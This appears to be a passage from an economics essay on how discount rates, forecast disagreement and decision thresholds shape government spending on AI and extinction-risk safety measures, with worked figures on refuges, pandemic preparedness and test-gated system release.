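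Asking better forecasters may not narrow the range of estimates. In the tournament that Clancy uses to study biotechnology, specialists and experienced forecasters debated the questions with one another before giving their final answers. He estimates that the specialists' answers still imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasters' answers do. That gap is wider than the 49-fold difference between discounting at 3.5% and at 0.1%. If opinions on AI differ as much, the choice of whose forecasts to use will affect an appraisal more than the choice of discount rate.

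### When the rate changes the decision

An appraiser who cannot defend a specific probability of catastrophe can instead ask how high the risk would have to be to justify spending. In Jones's model, under his main assumptions about how effective spending is, it is best to spend nothing if the risk of extinction over the decade is below a certain level.

| Who counts | Yearly discount rate | Lowest risk that justifies any spending |
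|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7% | 0.42% |
| People now alive | 1% | 0.24% |
| Later generations too | 1% | 0.071% |
| Later generations too | 0.1% | 0.0065% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should spend on safety in every case. If they put it at 0.1%, the decision depends on whether they count later generations. At a risk of 0.03%, it also depends on the discount rate, because even if they count later generations, spending is worthwhile at a discount rate of 0.1% but not at 1%. The debate over discounting therefore matters most to people who think the risk is small but real.

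The discount rate can also change which measure is worth more. Suppose one measure lowers the chance of extinction in year 10 by 0.1 percentage points, as before. Another costs the same and lowers the chance of a smaller disaster by 0.5 points. That disaster would halve the world's population from year 10 to year 40, after which it would recover. At 3.5%, preventing the smaller disaster is worth more, with a value of 0.26 billion discounted person-years compared with 0.16 billion for preventing extinction. At 1%, the values are 0.47 billion and 0.72 billion, so preventing extinction is worth more.

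The discount rate matters most for measures that do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge whose residents could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. Suppose a refuge gives humanity an additional 0.1% chance of recovering from a disaster in year 10, and the population takes 200 years to return to 8 billion. Ignoring the few people who live in the meantime, the expected gain is about 150,000 discounted person-years at a rate of 3.5%, 98 million at 1% and 6.5 billion at 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley think that governments should spend on refuges only what present citizens are willing to pay, and that people who care about the distant future should try to increase that willingness. Under this proposal voters decide how much later generations count, so the theorem could affect spending only by influencing voters.

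### Acting without a defensible probability

Some officials may reject even a rough range for the probability of AI catastrophe. Without one, they cannot calculate the expected benefit of safety spending, so they have nothing to discount. Raising the discount rate to allow for their ignorance would only hide the fact that the probability is missing. They also cannot treat the risk as zero, because zero is an estimate too.

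Some safety measures would pay for themselves by preventing more familiar harms. Shulman and Thornley make this argument about pandemics. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics on that scale have occurred about once a century. Lowering their yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their proposed package would cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, and any protection against worse pandemics comes at no extra cost. Stronger security for hospitals and power grids might also pay for itself if it prevented enough ordinary cyberattacks, even if no AI system ever attacked those facilities.

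Officials can also fund safety tests before they decide. Bostrom models a decision-maker who has no idea how dangerous a new system is and gives equal probability to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%. The system then fails safety tests with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly, which does better in every scenario than choosing a launch date in advance. An official might reject the assumption that the seven levels are equally likely. But officials can make a release depend on test results without agreeing on the starting probabilities, as long as the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.
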